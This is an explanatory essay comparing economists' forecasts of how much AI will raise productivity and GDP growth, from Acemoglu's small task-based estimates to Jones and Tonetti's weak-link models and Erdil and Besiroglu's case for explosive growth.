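Aghion and Bunel's exposure figure of 60 percent matters most and has the least support. It comes from a study of which human abilities AI can match, while the two studies they cite that looked at tasks directly found 18.5 and 19.9 percent. They also treat this share of tasks as a share of GDP, assuming that exposed tasks are not concentrated in a few sectors. If exposure is 20 percent and their other inputs are right, the gain falls to 2.3 percent over the decade. Their full range for the yearly gain is 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points, which includes Acemoglu's figure at the low end.

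The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, gives estimates closer to Acemoglu's. According to Cunningham's summary, its 2025 brief estimates that AI will raise productivity and GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, nearly 3 percent by 2055 and 3.7 percent by 2075. The group assumes that about 40 percent of GDP is exposed to AI, keeps the 23 percent, and lets the labour saving rise from 25 to 40 percent over several decades. Multiplying 0.40 by 0.23 and then by 0.40 gives 3.7 percent, which matches the 2075 estimate. The earlier estimates are lower because adoption is incomplete and savings are smaller. AI's contribution to growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then fades.

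The OECD's 2024 range of 0.25 to 0.6 points a year comes from *Miracle or Myth*, by Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024). They assume a saving of 30 percent per task, close to Acemoglu's figure, but they also model how savings in one sector affect others. Cheaper accounting, for example, lowers costs for firms that buy it, which adds to the gain. But the sectors that AI helps least become relatively expensive and take up a growing share of spending, which reduces the gain. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

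The OECD's 2025 report extended the method to all the G7 countries. It estimates that AI would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth if adoption is slow, and up to 1.3 points if AI becomes more capable and is adopted as fast as mobile phones were (quoted in Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth*, 2026). Labour productivity in the G7 grew only 0.6 percent a year from 2014 to 2023, so even the slow case would be a noticeable improvement. In a policy brief, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) attribute the differences among published estimates to the choice of modelling framework and its assumptions.

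### What happened with electricity and computers

Aghion and Bunel also estimate the gain without the formula, from the effects of two earlier technologies. Labour productivity in Europe grew 1.8 percent a year before the First World War, 3.1 percent from 1921 to 1932, when factories were reorganising around electric motors, and 1.4 percent from 1933 to 1938. In the United States, productivity grew 1.4 percent a year from 1984 to 1995, 2.2 percent from 1996 to 2007, as computers and the internet spread, and 1.0 percent over the next decade. If AI has a similar effect, it will raise annual productivity growth by 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points for about ten years.

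In both cases growth fell back to below where it had started, which is the best historical support for expecting a one-off gain. Aghion and Bunel think the gains from adopting a technology stop when everyone has adopted it. The comparison is rough, because the later period in Europe follows the worst of the Depression and the American one starts with the financial crisis, so some of the slowdown had other causes. The two episodes also can't show what happens when the technology helps to do research. Aghion and Bunel leave that out of their estimate and say it could raise growth permanently. They expect limited competition among the firms that supply data and computing power to hold growth down.

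### The formula under rapid progress

These estimates mostly use evidence from early language models, so this example assumes much better AI. If 60 percent of GDP is exposed, AI is profitable to use in 80 percent of those tasks and it halves their labour cost, the formula gives a gain of 13.7 percent over ten years, or 1.3 points a year. The table compares this with the published estimates and two more extreme cases, all using a labour share of 0.57.

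| | Exposed | AI pays | Labour saving | TFP gain over 10 years | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% | 0.07 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 6.8% | 0.7 |
| Rapid progress | 60% | 80% | 50% | 13.7% | 1.3 |
| Nearly everything | 90% | 90% | 90% | 42% | 3.5 |
| All labour free | 100% | 100% | 100% | 57% | 4.6 |

No choice of inputs gives more than 4.6 points a year over a decade. But the bottom row can't be right. If AI did all work at no cost, 57 percent of costs would disappear. The resources that used to produce one unit of output would then produce 1/0.43, or about 2.3, units, which is a gain of 133 percent rather than 57 percent.

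Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gets more out of the formula by letting the saving grow with each generation of models. He gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers professional tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. Each person worked with one of 13 AI models or with none. People with a model earned 81 percent more per minute, mainly because pay per task was fixed and they finished faster. Each extra year of model progress cut the time taken by a further 8 percent. Merali extends that trend five years ahead, to the middle of the decade, and gets a productivity gain of 175 percent. He also assumes that AI is cheap enough to pay in every exposed task, and so drops the 23 percent:

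$$0.199 \times 1.751 \times 0.57 \approx 0.20$$

This is 20 percent over a decade, nearly 30 times Acemoglu's figure with the same exposure. Much of the increase comes from entering a productivity gain where the formula calls for a cost saving. The two are close when both are small, but a worker who becomes 175 percent more productive needs 36 percent as much time for the same work, so the saving is 64 percent. With a 64 percent saving, the formula gives 7 percent.

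For changes this large, the gain depends on the elasticity of substitution. If exposed labour starts at 11 percent of costs (0.199 × 0.57) and becomes 2.75 times as productive, the constant-elasticity function gives the exact gain.

| Elasticity between tasks | Gain in output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% |
| 0.5 | 9.7% |
| 1 | 12.2% |
| 2 | 19.9% |

Merali's 20 percent is therefore right if tasks substitute for each other easily. Korinek and colleagues use an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which halves the gain. At that elasticity, even free labour in all the exposed tasks would raise output by only 27 percent, because the other tasks would still need doing.

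The gains in the experiment came almost entirely from analysis and writing. On tasks that required several steps in other software, the effect on earnings was too small to distinguish from zero, though Merali points out that participants used ordinary chatbots with little access to tools. Graders gave the strongest models' own answers more than 6 out of 7, while people using AI scored about 4.3 whichever model they had. If firms keep people in charge of such work, better models may save time without improving the result.

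### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only the tasks that people do now, so it leaves out new products and new jobs. The Penn Wharton group says that its projections omit new products and improvements in quality. The formula also measures only TFP, so it leaves out the investment that higher productivity brings. Aghion and Bunel's figures imply that the effect on labour productivity is eventually about one and a half times the effect on TFP. In the rapid-progress case above, 1.3 points of TFP growth would become about 2 points of growth in output per worker. Added to recent growth, that would put GDP growth somewhat above 4 percent.

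Added capital matters even more if AI replaces workers instead of helping them. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI performs 30 percent of the economy's tasks by 2030 and cuts the cost of each by about 55 percent. TFP is then 13.4 percent higher than it would be without AI, and GDP is 32 percent higher and grows 15 percent in 2030. The TFP gain is close to that in the rapid-progress calculation, but it takes six years instead of ten. Most of the difference between the GDP and TFP gains comes from capital, because when a machine takes over a task, money that was spent on wages is spent on machines instead. GDP also rises by more than twice as much as TFP in their two milder scenarios. The scenarios are illustrations, and the paper assigns them no probabilities.

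Hulten's theorem does not by itself imply slow growth, because the same method gives a small TFP gain alongside very fast GDP growth if the capital stock grows enough. The case for a small gain therefore also assumes that capital accumulates at roughly its usual pace and that AI does not speed up AI research.

### Whether AI stands still

Cunningham and Merali both criticise many of these forecasts for assuming, in effect, that AI stops improving. This criticism fits some forecasts better than others. The IMF's economists used Acemoglu's exposure, profitability and savings figures unchanged for Europe, but they limited their forecast to five years because the method doesn't capture longer-term transformation. The Penn Wharton group assumes that savings grow but the profitable share stays at 23 percent. The OECD's fast case includes improvements in AI.

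Korinek and colleagues' starting values for mid-2026 give a rough check on Acemoglu's forecast of a 0.7 percent TFP gain over ten years. They estimate that AI affects 14 percent of the economy's tasks and that firms use it for 10 percent of the work in those tasks. They assume that it lowers the cost of that work by 26 to 36 percent (0.30 to 0.45 log points). With their labour share of 0.6, the formula gives a TFP gain of 0.25 to 0.38 percent so far. That is between a third and just over half of Acemoglu's forecast, about two years into the decade it covers. The cost figures come from trials and from leading users, so the true gain may be smaller. But unless it is much smaller, or adoption stops soon, 0.7 percent is too low.

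The defenders' main reply is that better AI helps only if it improves at the hard tasks. AI Frontiers contrasts this with Korinek's view that difficulty is a continuum, and that AI handles harder tasks as developers add computing power and data. It mentions that AI has passed medical licensing and bar exams. These exams are easy in Acemoglu's sense, however hard they seem, because an answer key provides a clear measure of success. Progress on cases where nobody ever confirms the patient's illness would be better evidence against him.

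People who make this case can also accept that AI will keep improving and still expect modest growth. Better AI raises the inputs to the calculation, but none of them can go above 100 percent. Replacing Acemoglu's numbers with the rapid-progress ones makes the gain almost 20 times larger, yet it still adds only 1.3 percentage points a year to TFP growth. A forecast much higher than that has to include gains from added capital or faster research.

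## The case for growth of about 3 to 5 percent

Economists who expect growth of 3 to 5 percent accept that AI will become very capable, that firms will invest heavily in it, and that it will speed up some research. But they think total output will depend more and more on how fast the essential tasks that AI improves least get better, as AI makes everything else abundant.

### When half the work becomes free

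Imagine an economy in which people do all the work and spend half their time on tasks that AI then learns to do, free and in any quantity. If the elasticity of substitution between the two halves is 0.5, the constant-elasticity formula becomes

$$Y = \frac{1}{0.5/X + 0.5/Z}$$

where *X* is the work AI takes over, *Z* is the work left to people, and both start at 1. Once *X* is unlimited, 0.5/*X* disappears and output equals 2*Z*. If the displaced workers find nothing else to do, *Z* stays at 1 and output doubles. If they all move to the remaining tasks, twice as many people do those tasks, so *Z* rises to 2 and output quadruples.

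Moving the workers therefore contributes as much as the technology. Full reallocation is also a generous assumption, because a former bookkeeper would have to be as good a nurse as existing nurses. If only half the displaced workers moved, output would triple.

The growth rate then depends on how long the change takes. Quadrupling output requires growth of 9.7 percent a year over 15 years, or 4.7 percent a year over 30 years. The table gives the same calculation for other elasticities.

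| Elasticity | Output if workers stay put | Output if workers move | Yearly growth if they move over 15 years | Yearly growth if they move over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 6.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| 0.75 | 8 | 16 | 20.3% | 9.7% |

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, do similar calculations with shares of GDP. Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less at 0.3, the value they prefer. They then suppose that AI does all cognitive work, which they assume accounts for half of what workers earn, or a third of GDP. In that case, GDP would rise by 50 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, and by just under 20 percent at 0.3.

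Spread over 15 years, those two gains would add 2.7 and 1.2 points to yearly growth. Either would raise growth from its recent 2.4 percent to between 3.6 and 5.1 percent, even if AI did every cognitive task in the economy at no cost. The sum is rough. It counts some growth twice, because some of the 2.4 percent already comes from computers taking over cognitive work. But Jones and Tonetti's calculation also leaves the displaced workers idle. If they all moved into the remaining jobs, the 50 percent gain would become 100 percent.

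### Baumol's cost disease

The weak-link calculation compares the economy before and after a change, and in the 1960s the economist William Baumol described what happens in between. A barber gives about as many haircuts in an hour as a barber did fifty years ago. But barbershops have to pay enough to keep their staff from leaving for industries where productivity has risen, so haircuts become more expensive relative to factory goods. People keep buying haircuts rather than switching to more televisions, so a growing share of their spending goes to industries where productivity grows slowly.

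Total growth is roughly the average of each sector's growth, weighted by its share of spending. In a hypothetical economy, households spend half their money on things AI produces and half on things it does not. Output of the first group grows 30 percent a year, and output of the second grows 1 percent. The elasticity is again 0.5, and no workers move between the two.

| Year | Share of spending on the fast half | Growth of the whole economy |
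|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 15.5% |
| 5 | 22% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 7% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 2% | 1.6% |

The fast half never slows down. Its products simply become so cheap that further improvement hardly matters to the total.

Farming employed 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs under 2 percent today, according to Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*. Jones and Tonetti point out the same pattern in computers. The share of business income going to computers and other information technology rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously.

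Capital has kept its share of income because machines keep taking over new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 percent of tasks in American business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, while capital's share of income rose only from 35 to 42 percent. Newly automated tasks raise capital's share, and falling prices for tasks automated earlier lower it. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) show in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that these two forces can offset each other almost indefinitely. Growth can then stay steady, with capital's share well below 100 percent, even when machines do nearly all tasks.

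### Automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti measure how much automation contributed to past growth and use the result to simulate future growth. Firms in their model give each task to machines or people, whichever is cheaper, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3.

A firm switches a task to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The saving comes afterwards, because machines improve quickly and people do not. A telephone company that replaces its operators with an equally expensive switchboard gains nothing in the first year, but it gains every year after that as switchboards get better. This gives a short formula for TFP growth:

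TFP growth = baseline + capital share × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

The baseline covers everything else, including people getting better at their tasks. For American business from 1950 to 2023, the numbers are

$$-0.1 + 0.35 \times 3.6 \approx 1.2$$

percent a year. Machines improved at their tasks 3.6 points a year faster than people did, and nearly all TFP growth came from that difference. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better a college graduate today would be at writing essays or inverting matrices, without a computer, than a graduate in 1950. Probably not much, they think.

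They also calculate that TFP growth would have been 87 percent lower if machines had kept improving but firms had automated no new tasks after 1950. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of the economy's tasks, but capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, and the tasks still done by hand would have limited growth. Past growth came mostly from automating more tasks, which is the main reason to think that AI's effect depends on how many tasks it can do rather than how well it does a few.

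Jones and Tonetti estimated how many tasks firms automated each decade by having OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, list the essential tasks in each sector and judge whether machines did them in each period. They call this a "heroic measurement", and the results depend heavily on it. If the true rate of automation was half what the tool reported, machines' lead over people in American business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The assumed elasticity matters less, although with an elasticity of 0.1 the loss from freezing automation falls from 87 to 57 percent of TFP growth. The March 2026 draft carries a warning that the numbers may change.

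### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends part of its output on research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks in both production and research, which raises output and pays for more research. Ideas also become harder to find, so with the values they use, research spending has to grow 3 percent a year to keep ideas growing at 1 percent.

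The model runs at two speeds. The first continues the trend in American business since 1950, when machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. The second treats the whole economy like the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points. Because we can't tell from history whether machines will eventually do everything, each speed has three possible endings.

| Ending | Machines improve as in business since 1950 | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
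|---|---|---|
| 3 percent of tasks always need people | Growth rises slowly for at least 75 years, then falls towards 0.5% | Growth rises quickly, then falls towards 0.5% |
| People's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | Growth rises very slowly towards 19% | Growth explodes before 2060 |
| Machines eventually do every task | Growth explodes, but not this century | Growth explodes before 2060 |

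At the historical speed, growth per person rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. The three endings look the same for the next 75 years. At the speed of the computer industry, growth per person starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and is 9.6 percent in 2040. When growth explodes, the equations make income infinite. No real economy can reach that, so it is safer to read the result as growth far beyond anything on record.

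If people always have some tasks left, whether growth explodes depends on how strongly ideas feed back on themselves. The question is whether 1 percent more ideas leads to enough extra output and research to produce more than another 1 percent. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula for this feedback, using yearly rates in percent:

$$\Phi \approx \frac{\text{people's improvement} + \dfrac{\text{automation rate}}{1-\sigma}}{\text{output growth}}$$

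The automation rate is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Growth explodes if the formula gives a value above 1. At the historical automation rate of 1.7 percent, it gives (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7) / 3, or just under 1. At the computer industry's rate of 4 percent, it gives about 2.

The historical case is therefore very close to the threshold. If the elasticity were 0.5 instead of 0.3, all else equal, the formula would give 1.3, and growth would eventually explode in this case too. The choice of elasticity matters less for the coming decades, because an economy just above the threshold speeds up slowly.

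In one simulation, growth stays below 3 percent for most of the century. In the other, it passes through the 3 to 5 percent range in a few years. Jones and Tonetti regard these as extremes and expect an outcome between them, so a forecast of 3 to 5 percent is a judgement about where that outcome will fall. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) notes that the same paper yields business as usual under some assumptions and explosive growth under others.

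The fast simulation starts around 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent per person, but actual US growth has so far been about half that. Machines throughout the economy could still begin to improve as quickly as the simulation assumes, but its dates would then move later by the length of the delay.

Jones (2026) draws the same conclusion in less technical terms in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*: growth speeds up only when AI has automated the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. According to a Chinese translation of the article, *AI与我们的经济未来* (冷眸, 2026), he thinks growth per person could eventually exceed 5 percent a year if AI automates nearly all weak links. The translation includes his disclosure that he has been on leave from Stanford since 30 June 2026 to work for Anthropic, which approached him after he had finished the article.

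### Five assumptions behind an explosion

Moll and Imas, writing in September 2026, concede that explosive growth is possible in theory. They take the Solow model, which undergraduates learn, and let machines replace workers. In the ordinary version, adding machines to a fixed number of workers brings smaller and smaller gains, so growth from investment fades. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, each new machine adds about as much as the last, and growth doesn't fade. With parameter values that look unremarkable, growth in the model explodes within a few years. But Moll and Imas argue that such models need five assumptions to hold at once to produce double-digit growth, and that all five probably won't hold in the next 10 to 15 years.

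**Rapid growth requires automation that is fast and reaches the whole economy.** Moll and Imas expect AI to affect growth with "long and variable lags", a phrase they adapt from Milton Friedman on monetary policy. Even instant adoption in offices would not sustain rapid growth. In Jones and Tonetti's calculation, free cognitive work raises GDP by between a fifth and a half, depending on the elasticity. An economy growing 10 percent a year would pass the upper figure in under five years, and would then need other sources of growth to keep up that pace.

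**For growth to be faster, people have to keep spending heavily on what AI automates.** This is Baumol's argument again. Moll and Imas suggest that spending could instead shift to jobs too messy to automate completely, goods that need scarce physical inputs, and what they call relational goods, such as teaching, care and live performance, where contact with a person is part of what the customer buys. If AI made legal advice and software almost free, households could spend the savings on housing in crowded cities, where land is scarce, or on more nurses.

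Silicon Continent reports some experimental evidence for relational goods. Imas and Graelin Mandel tested how much extra people will pay to own something that others can't have, and found that this premium fell by half when a machine had made the item. That supports the idea that buyers care about human origin, but an experiment with scarce objects is weak evidence about the market for nursing, where many patients might be happy with a good robot at a tenth of the price.

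**Somebody has to buy the output, and firms have to invest to produce it.** If AI replaces workers, income moves from people who spend most of what they earn to owners of capital who already have most of what they want. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas discusses a version of this argument by the writer Martin Ford, who pointed out that the people who buy the products rely on jobs for their income. Adding AI to the economy is unlike adding millions of workers, partly because AI systems don't earn wages and spend them.

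The owners' savings could pay for more data centres and factories, and investment would then replace consumption and keep growth going, but only while firms expect to sell what the new factories make. Governments could also tax the owners and give the money to households. Weak demand is therefore a serious risk during a fast transition, but probably the easiest of the five problems for policy to fix.

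**AI must not cause cyber incidents that destroy economic value.** Jones explains that weak links make such incidents especially costly, because when output depends on every link, damage to one affects all the others. His example is someone using AI to hack the financial system.

In the constant-elasticity formula, the low elasticity of substitution that limits the gains from AI also makes disruption more damaging. Suppose software makes up 2 percent of the economy and the elasticity is 0.3. Unlimited software would raise output by less than 1 percent, but losing 90 percent of the software would cut output by about half. A real economy would find workarounds, so the loss would be smaller and shorter.

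**Explosive economic growth requires AI to automate research and make technology improve explosively.** But research is also limited by its weak links, the steps that are hardest to automate. Jones notes that computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Aghion, Jones and Jones find that cost disease can prevent explosive growth in ideas as well as in goods.

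If each assumption independently had a 70 percent chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be about 17 percent. The real odds are harder to work out because the assumptions depend on each other. For example, AI good enough to automate research would probably also automate other work faster. Double-digit growth may also not need all five. In the long-run growth formula, a falling labour share can bring growth close to double digits without any speed-up in research. That would take decades, though, so Moll and Imas's requirement that all five hold is more convincing for the 10 to 15 years they are writing about than for the long run.

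Moll and Imas do not offer their baseline of 4 to 5 percent as a forecast, and they say the uncertainty is enormous. But Moll has staked $40,000 on the low-growth side of the 15 percent wager, according to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The baseline already assumes a very large effect from AI. In the simple economy with an elasticity of 0.5, free work in half of all tasks produces about the baseline's growth rate whether the change takes 15 years and no workers move or takes 30 years and all of them do. Moll and Imas also point out that in Korinek and colleagues' model, growth reaches double digits only in the extreme scenario.

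### Will the weak links last?

One objection is that AI may eventually do the remaining tasks too. Jones and Tonetti agree that it might, and in their model growth explodes once the last weak links disappear. The economy can also become very large while some weak links remain. Suppose people do everything at first, AI gradually takes over 95 percent of tasks for free, and all the workers move to the other 5 percent. Even if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is only 0.3, output becomes 72 times as large. That increase would require growth of 4.4 percent a year over 100 years, or 15.3 percent a year over 30 years.

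So the disagreement is mostly about timing. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, on the grounds that automation will come sooner than Jones allows. The blogger also argues that the elasticity stops mattering once machines have taken over the weak links. The post puts 2040 growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario at 13 percent, compared with 9.6 percent in the March draft, so the simulated path appears to have changed between versions.

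Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that inventors will aim at the bottlenecks, because the slowest and most expensive tasks offer the biggest rewards to anyone who automates them. Jones and Tonetti's model captures some of this, since rising wages encourage firms to switch to machines. But new ideas in the model improve machines at all tasks together, so researchers can't choose to work on the bottlenecks. In the model's defence, inventors had the same incentive from 1950 to 2023, so the measured rate of automation already reflects it. That historical rate can't account for AI that improves itself, which Coey also raises.

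Moll and Imas avoid much of this objection by saying they are not arguing about the economy in 2080 or 2100. Someone who expects AI to run nearly everything by 2060 could accept their baseline for the 2030s.

Another objection is that new products might replace the slow ones. If a cheap drug prevented the diseases that put people in hospital, they could spend much less on hospital care. Jones and Tonetti's model has a fixed list of tasks. They argue that simply adding tasks would be misleading, because when every task is essential, a new one is another potential weak link and could reduce output. Instead, they treat inventions as new ways of doing old tasks. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor.

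That works well for tractors but less well for the drug, which makes a whole set of tasks unnecessary. Jones and Tonetti also tried a version in which people invent new goods that need new tasks. It made the model much more complicated, and many of its predictions were the same, so they left it for future research. Some slow products will still be hard to replace if customers want a person to provide them.

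Elasticities may also rise over time as people and firms find ways around whatever is scarce. Jones and Tonetti's model partly allows for this. The elasticity between tasks stays at 0.3, but firms can move tasks from people to machines, so the elasticity between capital and labour is higher. They therefore treat published estimates of the capital–labour elasticity as an upper limit for the elasticity between tasks. Those estimates average 0.3 in one review, and are 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7 in two recent studies.

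The published estimates of the elasticity are all below 1, which supports the weak-link view, but the size of the gain depends heavily on how far below 1 it is. In Jones and Tonetti's example of free cognitive work, an elasticity of 0.75 makes the economy 3.4 times as large, while an elasticity of 0.3 makes it less than 1.2 times as large. Spread over 15 years, the larger gain adds 8.4 percent a year, enough for double-digit growth when combined with other growth. All the estimates also come from economies in which machines could do far fewer kinds of work than the scenario assumes.

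## The case for growth above 10 percent

A country can build more machines, offices and roads by investing more of what it produces, but it cannot add workers this way. Those who expect double-digit growth think this is the main thing holding rich economies to 2 or 3 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, argue that labour is the only major input with this limit. If AI and robots could do everything that workers do, the limit would disappear.

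A bakery with one baker gains little from a second oven, because nobody has time to fill it. If it could buy a mechanical baker with each oven, every new pair would add as much bread as the one before. The bakery could spend part of its revenue on another pair each year and keep growing without hiring anyone.

### The accumulation loop

Suppose a country invests a share *s* of its output *Y* each year, and a share δ of its capital *K* wears out. Capital then grows by *sY* − δ*K*. Dividing by *K* gives its growth rate:

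$$\frac{\Delta K}{K} = s\,\frac{Y}{K} - \delta$$

With a fixed number of workers, *Y*/*K* falls as capital builds up, until investment only replaces what wears out. If machines can do the workers' jobs too, doubling the capital doubles the output. Economists write this as *Y* = *AK*, where *A* is the yearly output from each unit of capital and stays the same however much capital there is. Output then grows as fast as capital:

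growth = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

In Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, the United States had about 70 trillion dollars of capital in 2019 and produced about 20 trillion dollars a year, or 29 cents of output per dollar of capital. If we round this to one third and assume that 25 percent of output is saved and 5 percent of capital depreciates each year, growth is 0.25 × 1/3 − 0.05, or 3.3 percent. A fully automated economy whose machines produced no more per dollar than today's capital would therefore grow more slowly than Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5 percent. The table shows what faster growth would require, with depreciation held at 5 percent.

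| Yearly output per dollar of capital | Saving 25% | Saving 35% | Saving 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 3.3% | 6.7% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 7.5% | 12.5% | 17.5% |
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 32.5% | 47.5% | 62.5% |

Full automation keeps growth from fading, but how fast the economy grows depends on how much a dollar's worth of AI and robots can produce. For example, a dollar of output per dollar of capital and a saving rate of 35 percent would give growth of 30 percent.

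### The price of an artificial worker

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate this from the cost of the computing needed to replace a person. They use the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second. Hardware that fast cost about 15,000 dollars at 2023 chip prices. They assume that AI software will be as efficient as the brain, and that an AI system running on this hardware will do the work of one average American worker.

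In the model, growth is fastest when 70 percent of investment goes to AI workers and 30 percent to everything else. At that split, each AI worker has about 6,400 dollars of other equipment and produces about 32,000 dollars a year. The worker and its equipment together cost about 21,400 dollars, so annual output is about 1.5 times capital, roughly five times the present ratio. With a saving rate of only 20 percent, the economy would grow 30 percent a year before depreciation, even if technology never improved.

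This result depends heavily on how much computing it takes to match the brain. Carlsmith's higher estimate, 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second, raises the price of an AI worker to 150,000 dollars. Output per dollar of capital then falls to 0.3, about where it is now, and Erdil and Besiroglu agree that explosive growth looks unlikely at that price. They note that the cost of computing has been halving about every two and a half years. At that rate, a tenfold difference in price disappears in a little over eight years, so the higher estimate delays their result more than it refutes it.

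Depreciation is a bigger problem, because the model treats it as negligible even though the calculation of computing costs assumes that a chip lasts three years. If AI workers lose a third of their value each year and other capital loses 5 percent, average depreciation is about 25 percent, and growth at a 20 percent saving rate drops from 30 percent to about 5 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that doubling the saving rate to 40 percent would restore explosive growth even with 30 percent depreciation, and that some East Asian countries have saved that much.

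The figure of 6,400 dollars for other equipment is the most doubtful. In 2019 the United States had about 390,000 dollars of capital per worker. An AI worker needs no office or car park, but producing goods would still take factories, shops and power lines. If an AI worker needed as much other capital as a person does, each dollar of capital would produce about 27 cents of output a year, and with 25 percent saving and 5 percent depreciation the economy would grow about 2 percent a year. The model can assume so little equipment because it sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 1. In the same review, Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for that elasticity.

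Proponents expect AI workers to get cheaper and better in ways the calculation leaves out. A company can train one system and run it in millions of places, which nobody can do with a person's education. It can also choose its best system to copy, whereas employers have to hire people of widely varying skill. Software may also keep improving after it matches the brain's efficiency. Each of these would raise output per dollar without any change in the saving rate.

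Another worry is who would consume all this output. When a population doubles, output can double because twice as many people want the same things. AI workers don't eat or rent flats, so each person would have to consume far more, which may be hard without better products. Erdil and Besiroglu partly accept this, but point out that raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its richest residents would multiply GDP many times over without new technology.

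### Erdil and Besiroglu's odds

The accumulation loop is one of several routes to fast growth in their review. The idea loop, in which AI also does research, would make growth faster still. Even without either loop, output could jump during automation. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.5 and people still did 10 percent of tasks, nearly free machine labour would make output 100 times larger. If that happened within 17 years, growth would average at least 30 percent a year. It would require an enormous supply of machine labour. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the American workforce.

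They define explosive growth as world output rising at least 30 percent above its highest level in any earlier year. They then assess nine objections and estimate how likely each is to prevent such growth.

| Objection | Chance it prevents explosive growth | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | 10–33% | The gains are so large that some countries will allow it |
| Land, energy or equipment runs short | 10–33% | There is room for about a hundredfold expansion first |
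| Automation takes many decades | 10–33% | Delays of 30 to 40 years are about the longest plausible |
| AI is too unreliable to work unsupervised | 10–33% | People would have to keep a large share of tasks |
| GDP statistics miss the growth | 10–33% | Agencies' errors have not usually run in one direction |
| Research becomes harder | 1–10% | Adding AI workers raises output even without new ideas |
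| Customers prefer people | 1–10% | This probably applies to only 5 to 10 percent of tasks |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | 1–10% | None of them could replace labour in general |
| Physics sets a limit | 1–10% | The limits are too far away to matter this century |

They conclude that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not" if AI can do nearly all work, which on their scale means a probability of 33 to 66 percent. They consider any figure below 20 percent unreasonably low.

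If the nine objections were independent, the chance that none of them succeeded would be between 9 and 57 percent, or about 24 percent using the middle of each objection's range. An estimate of an even chance therefore rests on the assumption that the objections tend to succeed or fail together. Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons for this: several objections work only if the elasticity of substitution is low, and very capable AI would help to get around many bottlenecks at once. Both reasons are reasonable, but the estimate depends on how strongly the objections are connected, which nobody has measured. Because the estimate covers the rest of the century, it is also compatible with Moll and Imas's baseline for the next 10 to 15 years.

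### Two simulated transitions

Epoch AI simulates the loop more fully in *GATE* (2025). Spending on chips and research increases effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The compute used to train AI determines which tasks it can do, and the compute used to run it determines how many AI workers there are. Their output pays for more chips. In the model, tasks that improve slowly create bottlenecks, and expanding the capital stock quickly is expensive. Users can also add a fixed input, such as land.

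Cunningham reports that world growth reaches 30 percent a year by 2035 with the default settings. Growth is already 12 percent in a run in which AI has automated 40 percent of tasks. A simple calculation gives the same figure. If 40 percent of work becomes free and all the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, output rises 2.8 times when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, or about 12 percent a year over nine years.

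In GATE's default settings, a planner knows how the technology will develop and chooses the investment that is best for households over their lifetimes. According to Cunningham's summary, the planner's ideal AI investment for 2025, the simulation's first year, is about 25 trillion dollars, most of a year's American GDP. Actual investment was far lower. An optional setting makes the planner uncertain about AI, which Epoch expects to slow both investment and automation. The model also leaves out productivity growth from sources other than AI, which lowers its forecasts.

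Erdil himself has doubts about the 30 percent figure. He says that "my timelines for that kind of growth are longer" and that the model may be wrong, but he still considers such growth a serious possibility.

Korinek and Suh (2024) show in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that capital accumulation can become the main source of growth before AI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do every task that people can. They rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and assume that the limit of what machines can do rises exponentially. On any task within that limit, a unit of capital does as much work as a person.

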